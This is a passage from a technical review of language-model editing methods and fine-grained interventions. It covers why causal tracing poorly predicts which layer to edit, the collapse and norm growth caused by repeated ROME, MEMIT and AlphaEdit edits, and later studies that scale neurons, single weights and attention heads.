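| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the right answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the right answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make the right answer more likely |

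Hase and colleagues ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain than in the original test. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points in any combination of task and method. That largest gain came from using fine-tuning for fact forcing, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing almost exactly. Even there, they found it better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer. This is strong evidence against choosing a layer fact by fact, at least for short factual prompts in models of up to six billion parameters.

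One explanation is that an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose a block at layer 12 adds 4 to Seattle's logit. An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to Paris's logit will put Paris ahead by 4, even though layer 12 is unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured in the ROME paper that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, the choice among those layers hardly matters for editing, and the lack of correlation is less surprising. But the conjecture doesn't explain why edits also work well outside the middle layers.

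Another reply is that causal tracing was never meant to rank layers for individual facts. It measures which activations carry information about the answer, while editing requires knowing which weights can change it. Averaged over many facts, tracing did point to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this and still regard tracing as informative about how models recall facts.

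More recent work also found tracing to be a poor guide to which layer to edit. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a six-layer model entirely on invented facts, so they knew everything it had learned and could check what each edit damaged. Activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, was of limited use for choosing layers. The best layer depended on the editing method and the size of the change. Some researchers already skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, runs ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

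The result also gives less reason to infer from a successful edit that the edited block stored the original fact. ROME's formula works for any matrix, any non-zero key and any target, whether or not the matrix held anything about the subject before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, on the grounds that any linear map can be treated as an associative memory. A successful edit shows that the chosen block can control the answer, but the old answer may have come from elsewhere in the model.

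A fact's location should matter more for scaling than for editing. An edit writes new content into a block, but a scaling factor can only strengthen or weaken what the block already outputs. In the example above, an edit at layer 6 can install "Paris", but scaling layer 6 won't directly strengthen "Seattle" if only layer 12 supplies it. The fact amplification task doesn't show which block to scale, because its edits raise the right answer's probability and can write that answer into any layer.

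## Why do repeated edits damage a model?

Every ROME edit also applies a fraction of its change to other subjects. The effect of one edit is rarely large enough to change an answer about them, but keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and each new edit starts from weights that earlier ones have already altered. In early tests of sequential editing, some models broke down after only about 100 edits. Part of the cause was a bug in ROME's code that let a single edit wreck a model. Researchers have since fixed it, but models still decline gradually over hundreds or thousands of edits.

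### One edit that wrecks the model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with random sets of 1,000 CounterFact statements, applied one at a time and each about a different subject. Somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th ROME edit, the model abruptly lost most of its earlier edits, failed simple language tasks and became hard to edit further. They traced the collapse to individual facts. Applying one of these facts as the first edit also broke a fresh model. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits.

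ROME's formula divides by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, where k* is the subject's edit key averaged over several random openings. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that the released code used this average in some places and a different key in others:

change in W = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵘ)

Here kᵘ is the key the subject produces in the plain prompt, with no opening text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The mismatch does little harm when the two keys are similar. If they differ greatly, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the change enormous. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model.

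Suppose an unrelated subject has a key k for which k*ᵀC⁻¹k is 1. That subject receives about 10% of the edit's change if the divisor is 9.60, but 25 times the full change if the divisor is 0.04. The edited prompt still works in both cases because its own key is kᵘ, which makes the numerator equal to the divisor, so anyone who checked only the new fact would conclude that the edit had succeeded.

The keys differ so much because of an oddity of first tokens. Nearly all the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. A first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its activations look quite unlike those of later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of these subjects, their keys looked normal again. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers insert a special marker before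 every text, so the subject never comes first. Without the marker, they collapsed as well. (Llama 2 also had 21 collapse cases with the marker in place. Their subjects all end in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues did not work out why this matters.)

*Rebuilding ROME* fixes this by using the averaged key everywhere, a method it calls r-ROME. Yang and colleagues tested an equivalent fix on GPT-2 XL. The highest perplexity they measured after one of the dangerous edits fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But only 5% of these edits succeeded on the plain prompt, because a subject in first position still produces a key unlike the average. Adding a random opening to the prompt raised this to 100%. So these edits no longer damage the model, but someone who types the plain prompt will usually get the old answer.

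*Rebuilding ROME* then compares 5,000 edits to GPT-J, made either separately, each on a fresh copy, or one after another on the same copy:

| Version and procedure | New answer ahead | New answer ahead, reworded prompt | Right answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original code, sequential edits | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
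| r-ROME, sequential edits | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

With r-ROME, the model keeps nearly all 5,000 new facts, but its score on neighbouring facts falls from 80.6% to 59.5% when the edits accumulate (chance is 50%). The paper also lists declining performance on other tasks among the problems r-ROME doesn't solve.

### Damage that builds up

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) defines lifelong editing as a series of batches. After each batch, the model must give the new answers, including to reworded prompts, and its outputs on unrelated inputs must stay close to what they were before that batch. The second condition allows slow drift because it compares the model with its previous version rather than the original. A batch that lowers the odds of an unrelated answer by 1% would pass, but 300 batches that each did this to the same answer would cut its odds to about a twentieth of their original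 value.

The 2024 experiments on GPT-J show this kind of drift. Before the collapse, almost every new ROME edit succeeded, but the neighbours' score kept falling and the model forgot more and more of its earlier edits. With MEMIT, applied one fact at a time, the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits and collapsed later, after roughly 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm when Gupta and colleagues applied it first, so a sudden collapse can result from damage that built up gradually.

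General abilities can fail long before the collapse, as when MEMIT destroyed GPT-2 XL's ability to recognise paraphrases. A developer who tracked only whether new edits succeeded would see no warning.

Repeated edits damage some models more than others. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. After MEMIT edited Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for only 65.7% of the edited facts, and the neighbours' score fell from 89.5% to 51.6%. In GPT-J, MEMIT still succeeded on 98.6% of the edits, but the neighbours' score fell from 83.1% to 63.6%. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch, the neighbours' score fell less, to 73.7%, so the number of facts can't explain all the damage. With repeated batches, the program computes each new set of keys and targets on a model that earlier batches have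 distorted.

### The edited matrix keeps growing

One sign of this distortion is growth in the edited matrix, usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) tracked the norm over 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and it rose with all four editing methods they used. The norm also rises in ordinary fine-tuning, but there all the matrices grow together, while editing methods change only one or a few and leave the rest of the model as it was.

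Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, used a related measure, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In GPT-2 XL, this sum grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27% in any of the layers they checked.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 10,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, again in batches of 100. MEMIT increased the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, about doubled it.

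Even unrelated changes make the matrix grow somewhat. Suppose each of the 100 batches adds a change with 5% of the matrix's original norm. If the changes point in unrelated directions, their squares add up, so the total change is √100 × 5% = 50% and the matrix grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. If they all point the same way as the original weights, the factor is 6. Tenfold growth therefore requires larger changes than in this example, and perhaps the changes also reinforce one another. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) attributes the growth to a feedback loop, in which a larger matrix presumably makes the search for v* produce longer vectors, which enlarge the matrix further. The paper's remedy is to tie the length of each v* to a reference length from the original model, which lets the model take many more edits.

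A larger matrix produces larger outputs. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues ran the Llama model on 30,000 Wikipedia examples and measured the length of every block's output vector. Before editing, the MLP block in layer 8 contributed about 1% of the summed lengths. After 10,000 edits, it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited together contributed 85% of the total.

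The model normalises the residual stream before each later block, so a few very large outputs shrink the relative contribution of everything else. The paper calls this "importance hacking". The model can give the new answer partly because the edited layers now outweigh the others, but it needs those other layers for grammar, reasoning and the rest of its knowledge.

The residual-stream vector doesn't necessarily get longer. In GPT-2 XL after 2,000 ROME edits, its length was unchanged up to the edited layer but had fallen to almost half by layer 40. This is consistent with the larger outputs if later blocks respond weakly to inputs unlike those they were trained on. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* gives some evidence that editing does make the inputs unusual. Simple classifiers could identify almost perfectly which layer of the unedited model a residual-stream vector came from, but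 they often assigned vectors from the edited model to the wrong layer.

### Does the growth cause the damage?

If growth causes the decline, limiting it should help. The method ENCORE, from the same paper as the 10,000-edit test, adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective:

λₙ × ‖W_new − W‖²

ENCORE penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of the change, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. It also stops the search for v* as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one. Llama 3 8B normally assigns a probability of about 0.49 to a fact it recalls correctly, while a batch version of ROME pushed inserted facts to 0.99. Pushing the probability too high wastes capacity and increases the edit's effect on other inputs.

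| Method, after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B | New answer ahead | Right answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8% | 50.3% |
| MEMIT with the penalty | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 60.1% |

The penalty clearly matters, but it limits every change to the weights, including changes that leave the norm the same. The experiment therefore shows that staying closer to the original weights helps, but it doesn't isolate the norm as the cause. ENCORE also kept scores on six general tests near those of the original model, which is why its title says "without model degradation". Its score on the neighbours, 60.1%, is still far below the unedited model's score of roughly 89%.

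### How it compares with amplifying a block

An enlarged matrix resembles an amplified block in that the rest of the model counts for less after normalisation. What the block then adds for a given key is quite different:

- scaled block: αWk
- edited block: Wk + s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where rᵢ is the change that edit i was meant to make and sᵢ is the share of it that reaches the key k. The edits leave the old content at its original size and pile their leaks on top of it.

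Suppose Wk has length 1 and promotes "Seattle" for Pike Place Market. Suppose also that each of 10,000 edits has an rᵢ of length 3, and that 1% of each rᵢ leaks into the output for the market's key. If the leaks point in unrelated directions, they add up to a vector of length about √10,000 × 0.01 × 3 = 3. The block's output is then about three times as long as before, but "Seattle" is no stronger and now competes with a mixture of other answers. Amplifying the block by 3 would instead have tripled "Seattle" along with everything else in the output. Shrinking the edited block's output to its old length wouldn't repair it, because that would cut "Seattle" to about a third of its original strength.

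The growth is also uneven, since each edit acts mainly on keys that point in similar directions to its own. In principle, the edits shouldn't affect text that doesn't use those directions. But the 85% share for MEMIT comes from ordinary Wikipedia text, so the effects had spread far beyond the edited subjects. The experiments on repeated editing thus support the general worry about upsetting the balance between blocks, though they don't show how a model would behave if someone multiplied a block by a constant.

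### Editing only in unused directions

AlphaEdit tries to prevent the leaks by restricting where an edit can act. The method of Fang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Collect the edit keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are directions in the space of keys, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the collected keys use it.
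3. Keep only the directions whose eigenvalue is below 0.01, and build a projection matrix P from them. Multiplying by P removes everything outside these directions.
4. Multiply each change Δ by P before adding it to W.

If the collected keys didn't use the remaining directions at all, PK₀ would be zero, and the block's outputs for those keys would not change:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The full formula is similar to MEMIT's:

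Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As before, R holds the required changes in output and K₁ the keys of the new facts. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and is included to avoid disturbing those too, while the identity matrix I keeps the change small. MEMIT penalizes disturbing old keys, whereas AlphaEdit is meant to prevent it.

Take a block with three hidden neurons in which the old keys mostly use the first two directions, and let the edit key be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projection leaves only the third direction, so the edit must achieve its whole effect there. Ignoring the term I and the matrix C, the shares of the change that reach other keys are:

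| Other key | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), in the sample | 60% | 0% |
| (0.995, 0, 0.1), in the sample | 68% | 12.5% |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6), not in the sample | 48% | 75% |

In the middle row, the cutoff lets some of the change reach the key. This key uses the third direction only slightly, and if such keys are rare, the eigenvalue stays below 0.01 and the method treats the direction as free. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden neurons per block, and 100,000 varied keys will normally use all 6,400 directions at least a little, so no direction is completely free. The bottom row shows the effect of an incomplete sample. A key that uses the third direction heavily but was not in the sample receives more of the change than it would have without protection.

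After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Scores on six general tests held steady up to 3,000 edits. However, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the theorem about preserved keys doesn't protect everything a user would want to preserve.

*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) describes another way to lose the protection. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated institutions, each of which edited its own copy with AlphaEdit, and then combined the changes using a rule designed for MEMIT. Every individual change stayed almost entirely within the permitted directions, but up to 14% of the combined change, measured by its norm, fell outside them. Compared with one party making all the edits, the share of successful edits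 fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and the neighbours' score fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. A merging rule that includes the projection brought both scores close to those of a single editor.

### Past 3,000 edits

In June 2026 Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", repeated the original tests and then continued to 10,000 edits. They confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits. After that, the share of edited facts for which the new answer was ahead went as follows:

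| Edits | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 97.8% | 48.5% | 47.5% |

The recovery in GPT-J is strange because, if the model had lost its first 5,000 edits, 5,000 edits about other facts should not have brought them back. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. A fault in the test at 5,000 edits seems more likely than a real recovery, especially as all four models score almost the same there.

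Other groups' results also cast doubt on parts of the table. Sugawara and Okada report 97.1% after 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, about twice the figure in the table. The ENCORE paper reports 88.6% for AlphaEdit after 10,000 edits to the same model, compared with 48.5% in the table. For Llama 3 8B, the two papers' results are close, at 72.7% and 69.4%, so the decline in that model is the safest of these findings.

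Llama 3 8B also got worse on general tests. Its score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on MMLU and more on BoolQ, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. GPT-J's scores declined more gently and partly recovered, though its MMLU score was low to begin with and had less room to fall.

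Repeated edits also damaged safety behaviour. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's XSTest score was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although the edits were about ordinary facts.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of free directions. This is plausible, because the keys of earlier edits gradually use them up, and a block with 6,400 neurons starts with at most 6,400 independent directions. But that number is not a sharp limit, because a linear associative memory can hold more facts than it has directions, with some crosstalk between them.

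They also tried AlphaEdit on newer models. In Qwen2.5-3B, 2,000 edits succeeded 99.8% of the time and lowered the neighbours' score by only about four points. In Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of the edits succeeded, possibly because this model normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Phi-3 scored 49%, but its results on the test were near random even before any edit, so this score is weak evidence about the method.

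Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models in this study often wrote incoherent text, despite scoring well on tests that compare the probabilities of two answers. A fault in the code that generates text caused part of the problem. After Suresh and Hariharan worked around it, the unedited model wrote normally, but the edited ones still didn't, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the editing or another fault.

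### Which text defines what to protect?

Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually use Wikipedia text to estimate what to preserve. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) argues that this leaves mathematics and programming unprotected. Encyclopedia articles rarely use the directions that a model needs to solve a maths problem or write code, so these methods treat those directions as free to change. The neighbours' score can't reveal this damage because it only tests facts of the same sort as the edited ones.

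They replaced Wikipedia with text written by the model itself. The program picks one random token, lets the model continue from there, and records the keys. A random start gives more variety than the normal start-of-text marker, after which a chat model tends to produce stock openings such as "Certainly!". With AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B, the scores on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, were:

| Edits | Projection from Wikipedia | Projection from the model's own text |
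|---|---|---|
| 20,000 in one batch | 10.9% | 79.9% |
| 5,000 one after another | 0.2% | 56.6% |

The editing method is the same in both columns, so the choice of text accounts for the difference. A similar test on OLMo-2, whose training data is public, supports this explanation. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, estimating from a sample of the training data instead of Wikipedia raised the model's GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5%, though the edits were slightly less successful.

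In Qwen3, general-knowledge scores stayed near normal even with the Wikipedia projection, whereas Llama 3's MMLU score collapsed in the June study. The two studies used different models and numbers of edits, so abilities may not always fail in the same order. The maths result matches what Huang and colleagues found when they suppressed eight whole MLP blocks, where an intervention aimed at factual knowledge also damaged arithmetic most.

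### Lifelong editing in late 2026

Recent methods can take more edits, but they still fall well short under stricter tests. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B and found that existing methods began to lose old and newly edited knowledge after about 5,000 edits. HiEdit trains one small network to choose which layers to change for each fact and another to produce the changes. It beat its closest rival by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers per edit. Changing fewer weights may account for part of that gain.

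In September 2026 Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested their method, GLIME, on Llama 3.1 8B. GLIME fine-tunes five MLP layers on each new fact. At the same time it trains on a few earlier edits and on general examples of better and worse responses, and it removes the part of each update that overlaps with earlier update directions. The researchers applied all the edits one by one and then let the model write its answers freely, without showing it any part of the correct answer:

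| Method | New answer correct | Correct on reworded prompts | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| r-ROME | 7.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 3.5% | 4.6% | 71.4% |

r-ROME's 7.4% looks nothing like its 97.9% on GPT-J. The models differ, but so do the tests. In the older one, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, which can happen even if the model would actually write gibberish. GLIME is clearly the best at inserting facts here, and yet most unrelated answers changed. On questions that require combining an edited fact with another one, it was right only 18.4% of the time.

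### Leaving the original weights alone

GRACE and WISE avoid the growing matrix by storing edits separately. GRACE keeps them in a cache attached to the model, and WISE puts them in a side memory with a router that selects either the original or the edited weights.

In the table, GRACE preserved unrelated answers best, at 71.4%, but stated the new fact only 3.5% of the time. It scored 31.0% on an easier test, which gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer before it predicts each next word. A cache can evidently push the model towards the right next word without enabling it to produce the whole answer by itself. GRACE also changed some unrelated answers, presumably because the cache sometimes applies an edit to an unrelated prompt.

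Kwon and colleagues add that external memories slow the model down and handle complex reasoning poorly. External memories also can't remove information, because the old fact is still in the weights. This is a serious problem if the aim is to delete private data or dangerous instructions, though it matters little when correcting somebody's job title.

### Edits and later training

An edit also has to survive later training. The edited matrix gives the new answer only if earlier layers still produce a key close to k* and later layers still respond to the matrix's output in the same way. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the norms of the MLP and attention matrices had all risen in a copy of Llama 2 after full fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions. Such training could weaken an edit even if none of the training examples were about its subject.

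If so, a fact inserted at a probability of 0.99 should be able to lose more probability before the model stops recalling it than one inserted at 0.61, the average for the same method with early stopping. Early stopping protects the rest of the model, but it would also make the edit easier to erase.

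## Are interventions on smaller parts or on attention safer?

Scaling a block and making a rank-one edit both affect everything that passes through one output matrix. That breadth may cause the damage, and changing only a few neurons, token positions or attention heads may avoid it. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly to improve some ability rather than to look for side effects. Their results are evidence about safety only to the extent that they also measured other effects.

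### Multipliers for single layers and tokens

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, gave the attention output and the MLP output at each layer and token position of a small GPT-2 their own multiplier:

new output = (1 + βa) × old output

Here a is a learned number and β sets the direction. With β = 1 the model should prefer the right answer, and with β = −1 the wrong one. One of the two tasks was a conflict between prompt and memory: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The values of a were trained by gradient descent to flip the preference between Berlin and Paris. The loss also penalised changes to the model's predicted probabilities and the use of many multipliers.

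They compared this with adding a learned vector at each place, which takes far more numbers. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one intervention per layer and token, the vectors need about 1.46 million numbers and the multipliers 912. The two methods were about equally good at flipping answers while leaving other tokens alone. At one fixed setting, though, the multipliers did worse on every set of prompts. The score below is zero if every preference flips as intended, and otherwise gives the average shortfall in logits:

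| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Added vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Multipliers computed from each activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

A fixed multiplier is tied to a position, so it acts on the wrong word when the wording changes. The version in the bottom row avoids this problem by computing each multiplier from the activation it will scale, but it also lost most of its effect on the new template.

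Stoehr and colleagues checked for damage only by measuring the change in next-token probabilities on prompts from the same tasks. They did not test other facts, longer texts or general abilities, and their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a few multipliers can flip an answer, but it gives little evidence about what else they change.

### Boosting memories that the model rarely uses

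A value vector's gradient is proportional to its memory coefficient, so the value vectors of barely active neurons hardly change during training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters rely on a narrower set of neurons as pretraining goes on. Over the same period, the models become worse at learning new facts and forget more when they learn them.

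To test whether the first change causes the second, they took a fully pretrained model and selected the half of the neurons in each block with the lowest average coefficients (ignoring sign). They multiplied each selected neuron's input weights by

q × (average coefficient in the block) / (the neuron's own average coefficient)

They then trained the model on biomedical abstracts mixed with paragraphs about invented entities. With q at 1 or above, it generally learned more about those entities and forgot less than an unmodified model given the same training. With q = 0.5, it did worse on both.

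These changes are large. When q = 1, a neuron at a fifth of the block's average is multiplied by 5. When q = 0.5, it is still multiplied by 2.5, while a neuron at 0.8 of the average is multiplied by 0.625. By Kim and colleagues' formula, q = 0.5 weakens only the inactive neurons above half the average and strengthens those below it, although they describe the setting as reducing inactive memories further. This mix of effects makes its poor result hard to interpret.

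The tests for forgetting were six sets of science, commonsense and sentence-completion questions, with no arithmetic. They came after the model's further training, which could have repaired some of the damage from the boost. The same recipe isn't safe even for earlier versions of the same model, because it tended to hurt those from the early and middle stages of pretraining.

### Masking hidden activations

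Amplitude gating sets small activations to zero. In *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank the activations at one chosen point in every MLP block by size. They keep the largest until they account for 93% or 95% of an entropy-based total, and set the rest to zero. They apply this mask while the model generates text but not while it processes the prompt.

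They tried six points in the block, including its input, its two branches and its output. Some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Task | Masked activations | Unmodified | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Block input | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Choosing a tool, in-domain | Block input | 34.2% | 35.8% |
| Choosing a tool, out-of-domain | Up branch | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| JSON output | Up branch | 72.4% | 72.5% |
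| Questions about several documents | Block input | 32.0% | 31.2% |

The scores measure overlap with a reference answer or, in the two tool-choice rows, whether the output contains the right tool's name, and nobody ran the tools. The best place to mask differs by task, so no single setting produced all these gains.

Xu and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed, which an average doesn't show. In an earlier run on the out-of-domain tool prompts, masking the up branch fixed 34 of 781 answers and broke 10. Some of these changes may be noise, because four scores differed when they ran the unmodified model twice on a separate sample of 128 prompts. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce 34 fixes against 10 failures, but the researchers singled out this setting after seeing the results.

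Arithmetic was again easy to damage. A related method projected the block's input onto an estimated subspace, which mixes the activations instead of switching some off. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.9% to 8.4%. Masking only the input to the up branch had a far milder effect. In an older run on the same 1,319 problems, keeping 93% of the entropy total fixed 21 answers and broke 12, while keeping 97% fixed 11 and broke 16. The mask that kept more did slightly worse, but differences this small could easily be chance.

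### Learned factors that do little damage

The best case for fine control comes from *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its GAIN-FFN method learns a separate scaling factor for each hidden neuron in the MLP blocks and each dimension that enters an attention block's output matrix. The factors start at 1, and the original weights stay frozen during training.

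Adapting GPT-2 Large to medical abstracts lowered its perplexity on such text by 8.3%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 1.0%, and none of its scores on four general benchmarks fell by more than 1.1 points. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank correction to the weights, gave almost the same trade-off at a similar strength. It lowered perplexity on medical text by 7.4% and raised it on Wikipedia text by 1.1%, and no benchmark score fell by more than 1.2 points.

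GAIN-FFN and LoRA differed when models were adapted to eight kinds of text in a row. In GPT-2 Large, GAIN-FFN improved average perplexity on the earlier kinds by 12.9% compared with the original model, while LoRA worsened it by 17.9%. In Llama 2 70B, GAIN-FFN improved it by 8.1% and LoRA worsened it by 19.5%.

Yao and colleagues explain this with a proof that scaling a matrix's columns can't create outputs outside the space those columns already span. But if the matrix has full rank, that space is the whole residual stream, so LoRA can't leave it either. A simpler explanation is that the scaling factors stay close to 1. In the version that scales only attention, they ranged from 0.94 to 1.06. Each neuron also keeps its value vector's direction, so the method changes how existing entries are mixed without adding new ones.

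This shows that scaling MLP activations doesn't always do serious harm. But training chose each of the thousands of factors separately, using text on which a bad choice would have raised the loss, which is different from multiplying a whole block by 1.25. The study also didn't track whether the model lost individual facts, which perplexity and multiple-choice benchmarks can miss.

### One weight can matter more than a block

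Smaller changes are not always safer. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that in some models, removing a single weight out of seven billion ruins the output. These "super weights" sit in the output matrices of MLP blocks, and Yu and colleagues found them by looking for the extremely large activations that the weights cause.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in July 2026. In five models they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five others they zeroed the two largest weights. Some of the results were:

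| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1, from the list | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3, from the list | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| OLMo 7B | 2, from the list | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Zeroing one weight left Mistral with no measurable ability on the science questions in ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%. But when Huang and colleagues switched off eight whole MLP blocks in Llama 3 8B, the model could still answer questions from a document.

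For the bottom two rows, Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size rather than by the activations they cause, so they may have zeroed the wrong ones. The rows therefore don't show that those models lack super weights, and the paper's conclusion that the effect isn't universal goes further than this evidence. The results do show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Training only the important weights also failed. Training the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo 1B and freezing the rest lowered its ARC-Easy score from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLP output matrices instead raised the score to 64.2%, though in a single run. Both interventions trained the same number of weights, so that number can't explain the difference.

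### Scaling attention heads

Attention blocks contain many separate heads, which makes it easy to adjust one function at a time. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) did this to help models find information in long texts. LongChat-7B accepts 32,000 tokens, but when asked for one number from a 31,000-token prompt that listed numbers under random names, it returned the right one only 32% of the time.

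The researchers removed one head at a time. Removing some heads raised accuracy by 20 points or more, and removing others lowered it by as much. They then kept all the heads but multiplied by 0.9 the outputs of those whose removal had helped, which raised accuracy from 32% to 56%. Accuracy rose further when they also multiplied the outputs of the helpful heads (those whose removal had lowered accuracy) by 1.1. It dropped sharply when they instead multiplied the helpful heads' outputs by 0.9. A 10% change in attention outputs can therefore greatly raise or lower accuracy too.

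Even a single attention head may be too coarse a unit to remove. In the head whose removal helped most, one of the 128 output dimensions accounted for most of the gain, and removing some of the others made retrieval worse.

Lee and colleagues next learned one factor for each of the 1,024 heads from 50 artificial examples. Accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose to 80%, or 88% with a factor for every output dimension. They checked for damage with MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The score fell only slightly, from 42.5% to 42.3% with a factor per head and 42.2% with a factor per dimension. This is good evidence against general damage on short questions.

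The benefit is less certain for other tasks with long prompts. Factors learned for finding common words also helped with finding frequent words, but factors learned for either task did not transfer well to following variables through a text. All three tasks require retrieving information from a long prompt, so a factor tuned for "retrieval" may be tuned for only one format.

### Heads that change sides

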